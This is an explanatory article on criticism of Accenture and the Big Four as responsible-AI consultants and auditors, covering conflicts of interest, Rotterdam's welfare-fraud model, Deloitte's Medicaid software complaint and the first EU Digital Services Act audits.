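# Criticism of Accenture and the Big Four as responsible AI consultants

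## What the firms sell and what critics object to

Accenture and the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are among the world's largest professional services businesses. All five sell responsible AI services, which help clients with the principles, policies, risk assessments, tools and training meant to keep their AI lawful, fair and safe. The Big Four are networks of legally separate national accounting firms that share a brand. They audit company accounts and also sell tax work and consulting. Accenture is a consultancy with headquarters in Dublin and does not audit accounts. Since 2025 the Big Four have also moved into AI assurance, in which an outside party examines an AI system, or the way a company manages it, and reaches a conclusion that others may rely on.

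Deloitte (2026) reports about 470,000 staff worldwide and counts nearly 90% of the Fortune 500 among its clients. KPMG (2026) reports more than 276,000 people. Accenture took in $74.2 billion in its 2026 fiscal year (Fairfield, *Accenture CEO*, 2026), and more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with the company that year. Many organizations can therefore end up using the same risk questionnaire or policy template from one of these firms.

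### Advice, assurance and certification

The firms' brochures use these words loosely, and many disputes about the services turn on the differences.

A firm that gives advice works for the client. It might write an AI policy, rank the client's systems by risk or test a chatbot for errors, and the client's managers then decide what to do with the result.

Assurance has a narrower meaning, which comes from accounting. The practitioner examines something against stated criteria and signs a conclusion for other people, such as the client's customers, investors or regulator. That conclusion is worth little unless the practitioner is independent, meaning free of ties to the client that could bias their judgment or appear to. PwC UK (2025) launched a service offering "formal independent assurance" over a client's AI controls, under professional standards from bodies such as the International Auditing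 and Assurance Standards Board. It called this distinct from its older business of advising on AI risk and testing AI tools. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches mistakes, such as a rule that no new version of a model goes live until a second team has tested it. A reader of an assurance report on that control learns whether the company had the rule and followed it, but not whether the model makes good decisions.

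American accountants already have a template in System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which a certified public accountant examines the controls at a company that provides outsourced services. AI engagements will probably resemble these, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. In the same article, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination. The company that supplies the AI works out which risks it is trying to guard against, and its answer helps determine the criteria used to examine it.

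Certification means checking an organisation or product against a published standard and issuing a certificate if it passes. The main standard here is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and review routines through which an organisation runs its AI, so the certificate covers how the organisation works rather than any single model. KPMG (2026) announced that Schellman, an accredited certification company, had certified its international body. PwC Canada sells such certification to clients, according to Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026). Other certificates cover a specific product, such as the one KPMG's American firm obtained in August 2026 for its own AI agent under a private standard called AIUC-1. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests, including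 attempts to hijack it with malicious instructions and checks for invented answers.

In practice, the firms also use the term "AI assurance" for advisory work. EY's *G-Cloud 15 Service Definition Document* (2026), a catalogue entry for British public bodies, is titled "AI Assurance", but most of what it offers is advice on strategy, training and governance. KPMG Australia's *Helping organisations build confidence in AI* includes an AI strategy and a business case among the firm's AI assurance services. Deloitte (2026) uses its "AI Assurance offering" to "assess and advise" clients who are preparing for an independent evaluation, which is closer to advice than to the evaluation itself.

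In the oddest case, PwC worked with a British utility on a responsible AI framework and reports that it also provided "independent assurance". If the phrase has its professional meaning, PwC reached an independent conclusion about a framework it had helped develop. It may only mean a second opinion, but readers of the brochure can't tell. "Assurance" is a regulated term in many places, so Supkis Cheek prefers "evaluation report".

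### A bank buys help with a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank wants to adopt a model that predicts how likely a loan applicant is to repay, based on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. The firms advertise the services described in this example.

EY suggests starting with a readiness assessment, in which its consultants rate the bank on AI strategy, policies and procedures, governance and accountability, training, ethical foundations and third-party risk. The bank gets a report with a maturity level in each area and a roadmap linked to the EU AI Act. This assessment is the first work the bank pays for, and the roadmap also serves as a list of further work that EY can sell.

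The bank then adopts principles. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* lists governance and principles as the first of five priorities, followed by risk assessment, testing, monitoring, and a last group covering the workforce, sustainability, privacy and security. To apply a principle such as "we treat applicants fairly", someone has to choose a measure of fairness, perhaps equal approval rates for men and women or equal error rates, and a model that satisfies one can fail the other.

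Next the consultants list the AI systems that the bank builds, buys and uses, and sort them into risk tiers so that the riskiest get the most oversight. The credit model would be in the top tier, because an error can lead the bank to refuse someone a loan and because the EU AI Act lists creditworthiness scoring as a high-risk use. A tool that summarises meetings would rank near the bottom.

The tier determines the controls. For the credit model, these might include a named owner, a log of every change, an appeals process for refused applicants, and approval before launch. SecurityBrief reported that KPMG sells a similar package, which includes an evaluation when a new system is proposed, a central inventory, and validation before release. The bank can also buy "system cards", which KPMG's *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one* describes as a record of a system's development and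 performance.

PwC UK offers to test a model's accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness. For a credit model, testers could compare its predictions with the known outcomes of old loans, and check whether it turns down reliable borrowers in one group more often than in another. They could also check whether staff can give refused applicants the real reasons, and whether a trivial change in the data changes the score sharply.

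Finally, the board gets a report on the ratings, the test results and the remaining gaps. Fees can continue after the report. In 2024, Accenture introduced managed services that monitor clients' AI systems and controls, work that can go on indefinitely.

Consultants can charge at each of these points and at earlier ones, since the same firms also sell the business case for a model and the work of deploying it. Amazon and Accenture sell the five responsible AI offerings on a platform that runs on Amazon's cloud and AI services. Few prices are public, but on the British government's purchasing site, Accenture quotes £95 to £2,240 per unit per day for an AI service that includes a "quick start" in governance.

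If the bank wants something to show outsiders, it must also buy assurance or certification, and auditor independence rules limit which firm may supply it. The bank should check what the assurance provider's conclusion covers. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, told the Journal of Accountancy that examinations of how a system functions are more likely to take place at its developer, while those at companies that deploy AI may focus on governance. A bank that bought its model from a vendor could therefore get a formal conclusion about its committees and procedures but not about the scores the model produces.

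### The Big Four's move into AI assurance

On 2 June 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch AI assurance services. According to the article, the firms hoped to use their reputations in financial auditing to win work judging whether systems such as self-driving cars and cancer-detecting programs perform as intended. The same firms had already profited when companies began buying assurance for their environmental and social metrics.

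Richard Tedder, an audit partner at Deloitte, told the newspaper that AI assurance was "critical" to the adoption of AI. Marc Bena of PwC UK said that its service would arrive "soon" and that the firm already checked particular tools, such as chatbots, for accuracy and bias. Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, was much more cautious, saying that EY was "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance of an AI model and that none of the other Big Four firms was ready either. An audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had vouched for went wrong, and a model that keeps taking in data will not always react the same way to the same situation. City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* presented Morgan's comment as a remark about EY's launch date, but he was doubting whether an auditor could yet vouch for a model at all.

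The firms were entering a crowded market. Kissin noted that hundreds of British businesses already sold some form of AI assurance, but that most of the supply came from AI developers and some of it amounted to light advice or a check against a single law. That July the British Standards Institution, the UK's standards body, warned of "unchecked" operators and prepared a standard for AI auditors, according to CAalley's *New UK AI audit standard* (2025). These weaknesses are the best argument for the Big Four's arrival, because the firms employ licensed professionals who work under written standards and must consider independence.

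PwC (2025) announced its American service the day after the Financial Times article, and PwC UK followed in July. Bramwell (2025) reported in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* that KPMG's American firm followed on 25 September with services ranging from hands-on statistical testing of models to formal attestation. In April, EY (2026) announced assurance services for audit clients and other companies, covering AI diagnostics, governance, risk management and controls. In August, Deloitte expanded a range that openly combines "advisory and assurance services".

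By late 2026, all four networks were selling AI assurance, though its content differs by firm and country. PwC's American firm has a defined product, an "AI Risk Report" prepared under AICPA standards. In *Building trust in your AI systems*, the firm promises evidence that systems are "designed, deployed, and managed to produce consistent, reliable outcomes", which goes further than the assurance over controls offered by PwC's British firm. EY called the complexities of assuring AI "dynamic and still emerging" in the same announcement that promoted its new services. PwC, EY and Deloitte announced their services without naming a client, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many formal conclusions they have signed, or whether any of them covers how a model behaves.

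### Ethics-washing and the other objections

The broadest charge against responsible AI services is ethics-washing, which means using ethical language or procedures to look responsible without changing the conduct in question. The word is modelled on "greenwashing". Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, used it in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, a 2018 essay about ethics as a soft substitute for binding rules. A year later the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, complained in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay regulation. Wagner and Metzinger were worried about lawmaking, while the charge against consultants is that clients pay them for the appearance of responsibility.

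Ethics-washing is an easy accusation to make, so it should require a public claim, a gap between that claim and what the company does, and a benefit that the company gets from the claim. For example, a bank might advertise its lending as fair and independently checked when its own tests show that its model refuses reliable payers from one district twice as often as those from elsewhere. If the bank leaves the model alone and keeps running the advertisement, which brings in customers, it is ethics-washing. If it instead publishes the result and admits that it has not yet found a fix, the applicants are no better off, but the bank is not ethics-washing because it is not pretending. The case is less clear if the bank trusted a clean report from its consultants and the report was wrong. The judgment then depends on whether the bank corrects the claim once it learns of the problem.

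The benefit is usually the easiest part to show, because the firms advertise it. EY lists reputation first among the benefits of its service. Accenture and Stanford University surveyed executives at 1,000 companies, who estimated that a company's AI-related revenue would rise by 18% on average once it became a "pioneer" in responsible AI. Accenture says no company has reached that stage, so the figure is a guess about something none of the respondents had experienced. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company that expects to make money from responsible AI may do the work properly. The gap between claims and practice is far harder to establish, because test results and consultants' reports mostly stay private.

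Audit-washing is a close relative, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to look properly checked. Critics also make more specific objections:

- Firms that earn money from deploying AI cannot oversee it impartially.
- Their checks examine paperwork more than systems, a complaint that also arises over the yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.
- They help to write AI standards and then sell help in meeting them.
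- They encourage checklist compliance, in which a company meets a rule by showing that it took the steps and kept the documents, whether or not it prevented the harm.

Much of the scholarly criticism concerns AI auditing or consulting in general, and less of it studies these five firms. Some industry warnings are also general. In an article that CAalley carried, the British Standards Institution raised concerns about the "independence and rigour" of companies that sell AI audits and also develop their own AI. The concern may well extend to Deloitte, which works with technology providers to build controls into their AI products, but showing this would require evidence about Deloitte.

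## Earning money from AI deployment while advising on its risks

Suppose one firm quotes the bank with the credit-scoring model £3 million to install the model and £150,000 to assess its risks first. If the firm concludes that the model is unfit for use, it keeps the £150,000 but loses the £3 million. A consultancy with no part in the installation could give the same advice without losing any income.

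Suppose the bank goes ahead and, a year later, asks the firm why the model refuses so many reliable applicants. The cause may be the firm's own choice of training data. Accountants call the risk of bias in reviewing one's own work a self-review threat. People tend to go easy on their own work, and admitting an error could lead to a claim for damages. The managers who read the report will also decide who gets next year's contract, so the firm has a reason to soften anything that would embarrass them. Outside reviewers face the same pressure if those managers choose and pay them.

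A firm also has reasons to be careful, since it can lose a client and face a lawsuit if a model fails in public. But income from responsible AI work does little to offset the incentive to favor deployment, because much of that income, such as fees for monitoring a bank's model, also depends on the client deploying the model.

None of this proves that a firm has given bad advice. Better evidence would be how often the firms tell clients to stop after a risk review, and whether they do so less often when they stand to win the installation work themselves. But these reviews are mostly confidential.

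### The money in deployment

Accenture used to publish its revenue and bookings from advanced AI. According to CRN Asia's *Accenture’s US$3 billion AI bet is paying off*, it earned $2.7 billion from advanced AI in its 2025 fiscal year, three times as much as the year before. New bookings, the value of contracts clients signed, came to $5.9 billion, about 7% of the $80.6 billion Accenture reported in total. The category covered generative AI, AI agents and AI in physical machines, but not data projects or older kinds of AI, so the share of work connected with AI was larger.

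Accenture's advanced AI bookings reached $2.2 billion in the quarter to November 2025, double those of a year earlier. Constellation Research's *Accenture says advanced AI is so pervasive it won’t break it out* reported that the company then stopped publishing the number, saying AI had spread through the whole business. The totals had never shown responsible AI separately, and none of the five firms appears to publish such a figure. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what a firm earns from installing AI with what it earns from helping to control it.

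AI vendors also give consultancies incentives to sell AI. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced a $750 million fund for the consultancies, software companies and resellers that bring its products to customers. The fund supports prototypes, training and "usage incentives", and Google will place engineers alongside staff at firms including Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Consulting Magazine (2026) reported that Google will also co-fund client projects and pre-sale work. Kevin Ichhpurani, who runs Google Cloud's partner business, called the partners "important channels for distributing AI technologies". That role is awkward for a consultancy whose clients also pay it to advise them on whether they need the technology at all.

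Google's $750 million fund is open to a network of 120,000 members, and Google has not said how much each firm will receive. Some of the fund will pay for security assessments, which could make deployments safer. The Next Web's *Google puts $750 million behind the consultants it needs* (2026) reported that KPMG pledged $100 million and PwC $400 million of their own money, and that partners can earn up to $7.05 for every dollar spent on Google Cloud.

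Accenture told investors in March 2026 that it expected to more than double its work with newer partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). Two months later, KPMG announced a global alliance with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* that KPMG would build Claude into the platform it uses for client work and give all its staff access. KPMG also became Anthropic's preferred consulting partner for private equity and will help investment firms deploy AI in the companies they own. PwC announced a Claude deal the same week.

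If one of those companies asked KPMG whether Claude was safe to use with its payroll data, KPMG could lose a project and embarrass a business partner by saying no. KPMG says the alliance is not exclusive and it still works with Microsoft and Google. Having several partners weakens its incentive to recommend one vendor's model over another's, but KPMG still earns more if the client buys some AI than if it buys none.

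A rival consultant argued against these deals in Fast Company Middle East's *How Google’s partnership with consultants could derail enterprise AI adoption*. The writer predicts that consultants with sales incentives will put speed ahead of security and compliance, and will tie clients to one vendor when they need the freedom to switch. The writer admits that their own consultancy is cleared to sell products made by Xerox, one of its clients. The article does not document any client being harmed.

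In January 2026 Accenture also announced an agreement to acquire Faculty, a British AI company with experience of AI safety work. Faculty won a government contract for AI safety research in 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice *AI Safety Research Services* (2023). In November 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute hired Faculty to survey how people use language models for crime and other undesirable purposes, according to Rainbow Radio Online's *british ai startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025).

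Faculty also made money by reselling AI models, notably OpenAI's, and advising customers on their use, according to Jolly (2025) in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*. On Faculty's website, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanks the company for helping with red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Faculty was therefore selling OpenAI's models and testing them for OpenAI while advising the government on the misuse of such models. Some critics, including Green Party members, raised concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Digital Watch's *Faculty AI develops AI for military drones*. The commercial work may also have given Faculty the knowledge that made its safety research useful.

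### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them every year. In 2017 it began using a machine learning model built by Accenture to choose whom to investigate. Accenture praised the system's "sophisticated data-driven approach" as an example to other cities and promised in its publicity that citizens would get unbiased outcomes. The city took over development in 2018 and suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review.

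WIRED magazine and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, later obtained the model, its code and its training data. The Pulitzer Center republished their investigation as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills, the length of their last relationship and caseworkers' opinions of their appearance. It ran this information through 500 decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, and combined the answers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score. People in the top tenth were at risk of investigation, and the city selected about 1,000 a year on average. Some had to produce bank statements, while others had officials come into their homes, go through the laundry and count toothbrushes.

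The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, about half of which had found a violation. Only 52 of the people investigated were under 27, while a sample representative of the city's welfare population would have included about 880, yet being young raised the score more than any other trait. The data did not distinguish honest mistakes on forms from deliberate fraud. The model registered only whether a caseworker had commented on someone's motivation, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a comment saying the opposite.

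The journalists started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his details one at a time to see the effect of each. Anyone ranked above 27,000 was at risk of investigation.

| Change to the profile | Places moved up | New rank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
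| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The man also counted as high risk if he was instead an Arabic-speaking migrant who spoke no Dutch, shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and had a caseworker who doubted that he would find a job. Among the real people in the training data, those who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to count as high risk as those who had. Parents were just over twice as likely as people without children.

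The model was not very good at finding violations either. Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's own evaluation, in which the model performed 50% better than random selection. At that rate, if checking 100 people at random found 20 violations, checking 100 people selected by the model would find about 30. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, examined a graph of the model's correct and false alarms and called the results "essentially random guessing".

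The journalists could show which groups the model flagged, but the city withheld the data they needed to tell whether those groups broke the rules more often. They also had to test the model on its training data, which did not represent everyone on welfare.

It is hard to say how much of this was Accenture's fault, because the journalists tested the model that Rotterdam used in 2020, two years after the city had taken over, and their results don't show which flaws dated from Accenture's work. The city was responsible for what it did after that. Its code included a check for whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city never used it. It did run similar tests, found that some groups were over-represented, removed some of the variables and kept using the model until the suspension.

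There isn't enough published evidence to call Accenture's fairness claim ethics-washing. Accenture made the claim publicly and stood to benefit from it, because the project served as an advertisement to other cities. But the charge also requires that the model Accenture delivered fell short of the claim, and nobody has published a test of that version. Emails or test results showing what Accenture knew in 2017 could settle the matter. The accusation fits the city better. In 2021 Richard Moti, a city councillor, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output", although the city's own tests found uneven selection. But it still matters whether Moti knew about those tests.

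Consulting firms, which often sell welfare fraud detection algorithms, put fraud at nearly 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors estimate 0.2% to 0.4%, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The sales pitch for these algorithms deserves suspicion because the higher estimate makes them look like a much better investment. Lighthouse Reports criticized the industry and did not attribute the 5% figure to Accenture.

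### The complaint over Deloitte's Medicaid software

Deloitte faces a related accusation in Texas, where its software, TIERS, helps decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. TIERS applies eligibility rules that people have written and, in the words of Deloitte's contract, "automates complex rule-based processing". Unlike Rotterdam's model, it does not learn patterns from past cases, so many people would not call it AI.

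In January 2024 three American advocacy groups, the National Health Law Program, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte. Upturn's *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024) alleges that faults in TIERS harmed hundreds of thousands of Texans, and that Deloitte had known for years about similar faults in other states. The groups also argue that Deloitte failed to show that it met the US government's principles for responsible automated decisions. Deloitte rejected the complaint as "without merit", according to Axios' *Software errors forced many to lose Medicaid, complaint to FTC alleges*.

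Some official evidence supports the claim that the system failed. In October 2024 the groups sent the FTC Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), which quotes a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Federal Medicaid officials had found that system errors removed about 100,000 eligible Texans from the programme. In some cases the software had miscalculated how long a woman's coverage should last after she gave birth. The finding does not show how much of the blame belongs to Deloitte rather than the state. In Tennessee, a federal court found "systemic errors" in another system that Deloitte had built, but the defendant was a state official.

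The FTC does not appear to have announced any finding against Deloitte, so the groups' accusations of unfair and deceptive conduct remain allegations. One is that Deloitte routinely charges states extra, often significant, fees before it makes necessary changes to the software. If that is true, Deloitte can earn money by repairing its own mistakes and has less reason to look for them before a customer complains.

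### What the independence rules cover

The firms can reasonably argue that the people who built a system know where the data came from and which shortcuts they took, while an outsider with limited access may miss both. The Big Four can also point to professional codes that require independence when they provide assurance.

Those codes cover only part of what the firms sell. The international ethics code for accountants, on which many national bodies base their own rules, requires independence in financial audits and other assurance work. Accountants must look for threats to their independence, such as self-review or dependence on a client's fees, and turn down the work if they cannot reduce a threat to an acceptable level. Audit laws are stricter but apply to fewer cases. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed company from selling it certain other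 services, including the design of financial information systems. EU law also bans auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers from selling them certain services, but has its own list.

If KPMG audits the bank's accounts, the law may prevent it from building the credit model. If another firm audits them, KPMG can build the model and advise on its risks, because neither job is assurance. Signing an independent conclusion about its own model would then conflict with the ethics code, but the bank may never ask for one, in which case the strictest protection never applies.

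The rules also don't fit alliances with AI vendors well, because they focus on the examiner's ties to the organisation it examines. Suppose PwC provided assurance over a bank's customer service tool that ran on Claude. The bank would be the client and Anthropic only its supplier. PwC's deal with Anthropic might not break any rule, but readers of PwC's report would want to know about it.

Accenture is largely outside this system because it is not an accounting firm. It can install a client's AI, assess its risks and then monitor it for a fee. The client has to rely on the contract, Accenture's own policies and general law, or hire someone else to check the work.

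An outside auditor may not be independent in practice if the client controls the audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared AI audits by academics, journalists, governments, campaign groups, law firms and consultancies. They found that consultancies' audits were "subordinate to client needs" and had mostly unclear effects, while journalists' audits had the most impact. In one case HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a small consultancy, and decided what the audit would cover. HireVue later announced that it would stop using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the FTC. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit.

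Birhane and colleagues mention that Deloitte and Accenture sell audits, but they base their conclusions about consultancies on three small firms. Those conclusions may or may not apply to larger firms. Deloitte can afford to lose a client that would be vital to a small consultancy, but it may also have far more work to lose from that client if an audit goes badly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for auditing the companies that develop the most capable AI. It calls for "strict boundaries" between assurance and other work such as consulting, and says an audit firm should not depend on any single client for a material share of its revenue. Other fields typically set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Payment should never depend on the result, but an auditor with a fixed fee may still worry about being hired again. The paper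 therefore calls for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, regulators or an industry levy. It does not choose between them because there is little evidence on how well they work.

A limit on fees from one client would rarely affect a firm as large as Deloitte, but a ban on mixing consulting with assurance could. Read strictly, the ban would stop KPMG from auditing Anthropic while helping to deploy Anthropic's models. The proposal covers only leading AI developers, so it would not help the bank. It also does not exclude the Big Four, since it lists accounting firms among the possible auditors and suggests that large firms work with specialists. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain business if companies adopted its proposals.

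A client can separate the two jobs and still use what the builders know. Former employees of AI companies have rare expertise but also conflicts of interest, so Brundage and colleagues suggest giving them narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no stake in the company. The bank could similarly have the firm that built its model hand over the test results and explain the design, while a different firm draws the conclusions.

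## Whether the checks examine AI systems or only paperwork

Most of the firms' AI assurance reports are private, so the best public evidence comes from audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, which must undergo an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. Several of the audited duties concern recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos each user sees.

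The first 19 DSA audit reports appeared in late 2024 and ran to almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* counts 17 audits by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Testing compliance with one law differs from checking a bank's credit model, but the DSA audits show how the firms work when regulators and critics can read the results.

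### Who chooses the auditor

The platform chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, the platform must also check that the auditor is independent before hiring it.

The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These conditions are stricter than the rules for ordinary consulting. For example, KPMG could not help TikTok design its risk controls in spring and then audit them in autumn. The same firm may still audit both the controls and the platform's accounts.

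The independence conditions do not stop a platform from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. The auditor also examines whether the platform complied with those conditions. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO therefore assessed its own independence from X, formerly Twitter, and reached a positive conclusion.

### EY checks a Facebook setting

The DSA requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking content to let users switch between them at any time. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will like).

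To audit such a duty, EY needed criteria for deciding whether Facebook had met it. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY copied the text of the law and added "Management's definition" of a term where Meta, Facebook's owner, had one. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel could not find any place in the report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

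EY then "inspected the Facebook service" and found that users could easily select and change their preferred option. It concluded that Facebook had complied with the duty to let users switch. Campaign groups had complained, however, that Facebook's option without profiling did not stay selected. EY did not mention this problem, and its criteria did not address whether a choice has to last.

Although checking for a missing option is a modest test, the audit still found a real fault in a product. Meta (2024) reported that Facebook Dating had not let users turn off recommendations based on their activity. Meta fixed this in February 2024.

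A platform's definition of a term can determine an audit's result before the auditor inspects anything. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The Facebook audit used the age that users had stated, so a 13-year-old who entered 19 would count as an adult. Meta had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors, and EY reached a positive conclusion.

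Meta's definition has some support in the law, because under the same article platforms need not process extra personal data to work out who is a minor. But under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, a self-declared age is not enough for age checks. The guidelines are not binding, but in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for that part of the law.

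### No assurance on the algorithms

EY wrote in its *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) that it had examined only certain aspects of YouTube's algorithms and gave no form of assurance on their "design, operation, and monitoring". It explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since those are reasons to test an algorithm. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

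EY also wrote that only Google, which owns YouTube, and the regulators should use its report. YouTube's users can read it, but EY told them not to rely on it.

EY looked at more than paperwork. Its staff inspected code and documentation for YouTube's recommender system and checked that the main parameters matched the public description. They also compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings. Neither check shows whether the system steers teenagers towards videos about eating disorders, for example. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce such risks, but Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for doing so.

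The Commission's rules allow this approach because they require auditors to test algorithms only where they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider tests necessary. The introduction to the rules is more demanding and says that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests", such as experiments in simulated environments. Meta reported that more than 40 employees spent over 20,000 hours on its first audit, producing documents, answering requests for information and meeting the auditor.

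### Four reports compared

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares EY's first audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram with KPMG's audit of TikTok on three groups of duties that involve algorithms. Two of the researchers read each report in full, and the team recorded what the auditors said they had checked, the evidence they cited, the limits they admitted and their conclusions.

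| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Confirmed that the setting was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that changes worked throughout the period |
| Protect minors from advertising based on profiling | Said it had validated the sorting of adults and minors, but gave no accuracy figures | Relied on the age that users stated | Left age detection unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
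| Keep sensitive personal data out of ad targeting | Confirmed that advertisers could not select such data | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

The same firm used quite different tests for the same duty at YouTube and Facebook, while its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, was more candid about what it could not establish. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits. YouTube received positive conclusions on thin published evidence. A reader who compared only the conclusions might mistake KPMG's greater care for worse performance by TikTok.

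Checking for blocked keywords or missing menu options also misses indirect targeting. An advertiser who cannot select "diabetes" may still reach people with diabetes by choosing other interests they tend to share.

Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential versions may describe better tests. They also could not confirm that the auditors did what they reported.

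The researchers propose adding tests with automated accounts. Testers could create accounts for minors and adults that differ only in age, have them watch videos on the same topics for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and count the related advertisements. This would examine what the platform does to its users. But the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts saw significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts. That inference goes too far, because a small experiment can miss a real difference, and a gaming advertisement beside a gaming video may have nothing to do with the viewer's data. The researchers accept that current tests of this kind are artificial and hard to replicate, and that conventional audits would still have to cover security, governance and the other duties.

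### Disclaimers during investigations

EY reached no conclusion (a "disclaimer of opinion") on 14 of the provisions that applied to Facebook because the Commission was investigating them. KPMG did the same with six of TikTok's. These provisions cover some of the most important duties, including the assessment of risks to society and the safety of minors.

The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases, according to Albert's account of its position paper. The group's reason is that the Commission may hold relevant evidence that the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

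The first reason is partly valid, since an auditor should not claim certainty while important evidence may be missing. The DSA also lets an auditor omit a conclusion if it explains why. But the auditor has a legal right to the platform's data, staff and systems, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. EY could have reported what it found and added that the Commission might know more. An investigation is also a good reason to doubt that a platform complies, and the Commission's rules call for more testing when there are reasonable doubts.

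The disclaimers make it almost impossible to compare the auditors' opinions with the Commission's later findings. In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked an easy and accessible way to report illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* adds that the preliminary findings also included objections to Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions and to Meta's and TikTok's treatment of researchers who wanted public data. In the first round of audits, EY had given no conclusion on Facebook's main duties in any of these areas, and KPMG had given none on TikTok's duty to researchers, so the audits neither warned of these problems nor cleared the platforms of them.

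Meta announced that "over 90% of conclusions" in its EY audit showed full compliance and that none were "adverse". That percentage covers only the 54 provisions on which EY reached a conclusion. Including the other 14 lowers it to about 72%. Meta described the conclusions that fell short of full compliance as "except for", a category that EY's report on YouTube labels as negative.

Meta's announcement comes close to audit-washing. Meta wrote that the audit and its own follow-up reports showed it had measures in place "for all areas in scope", although EY had reached no conclusion on several of those areas. The announcement did disclose and explain the 14 gaps. The misleading impression came from Meta's summary, since EY had stated the limits of its work.

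### X changes its auditor

X hired FTI Consulting, an American consultancy outside the Big Four, for its first audit. FTI reached conclusions on X's duties to address risks to society even though the Commission was already investigating how X handled those risks. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on these duties.

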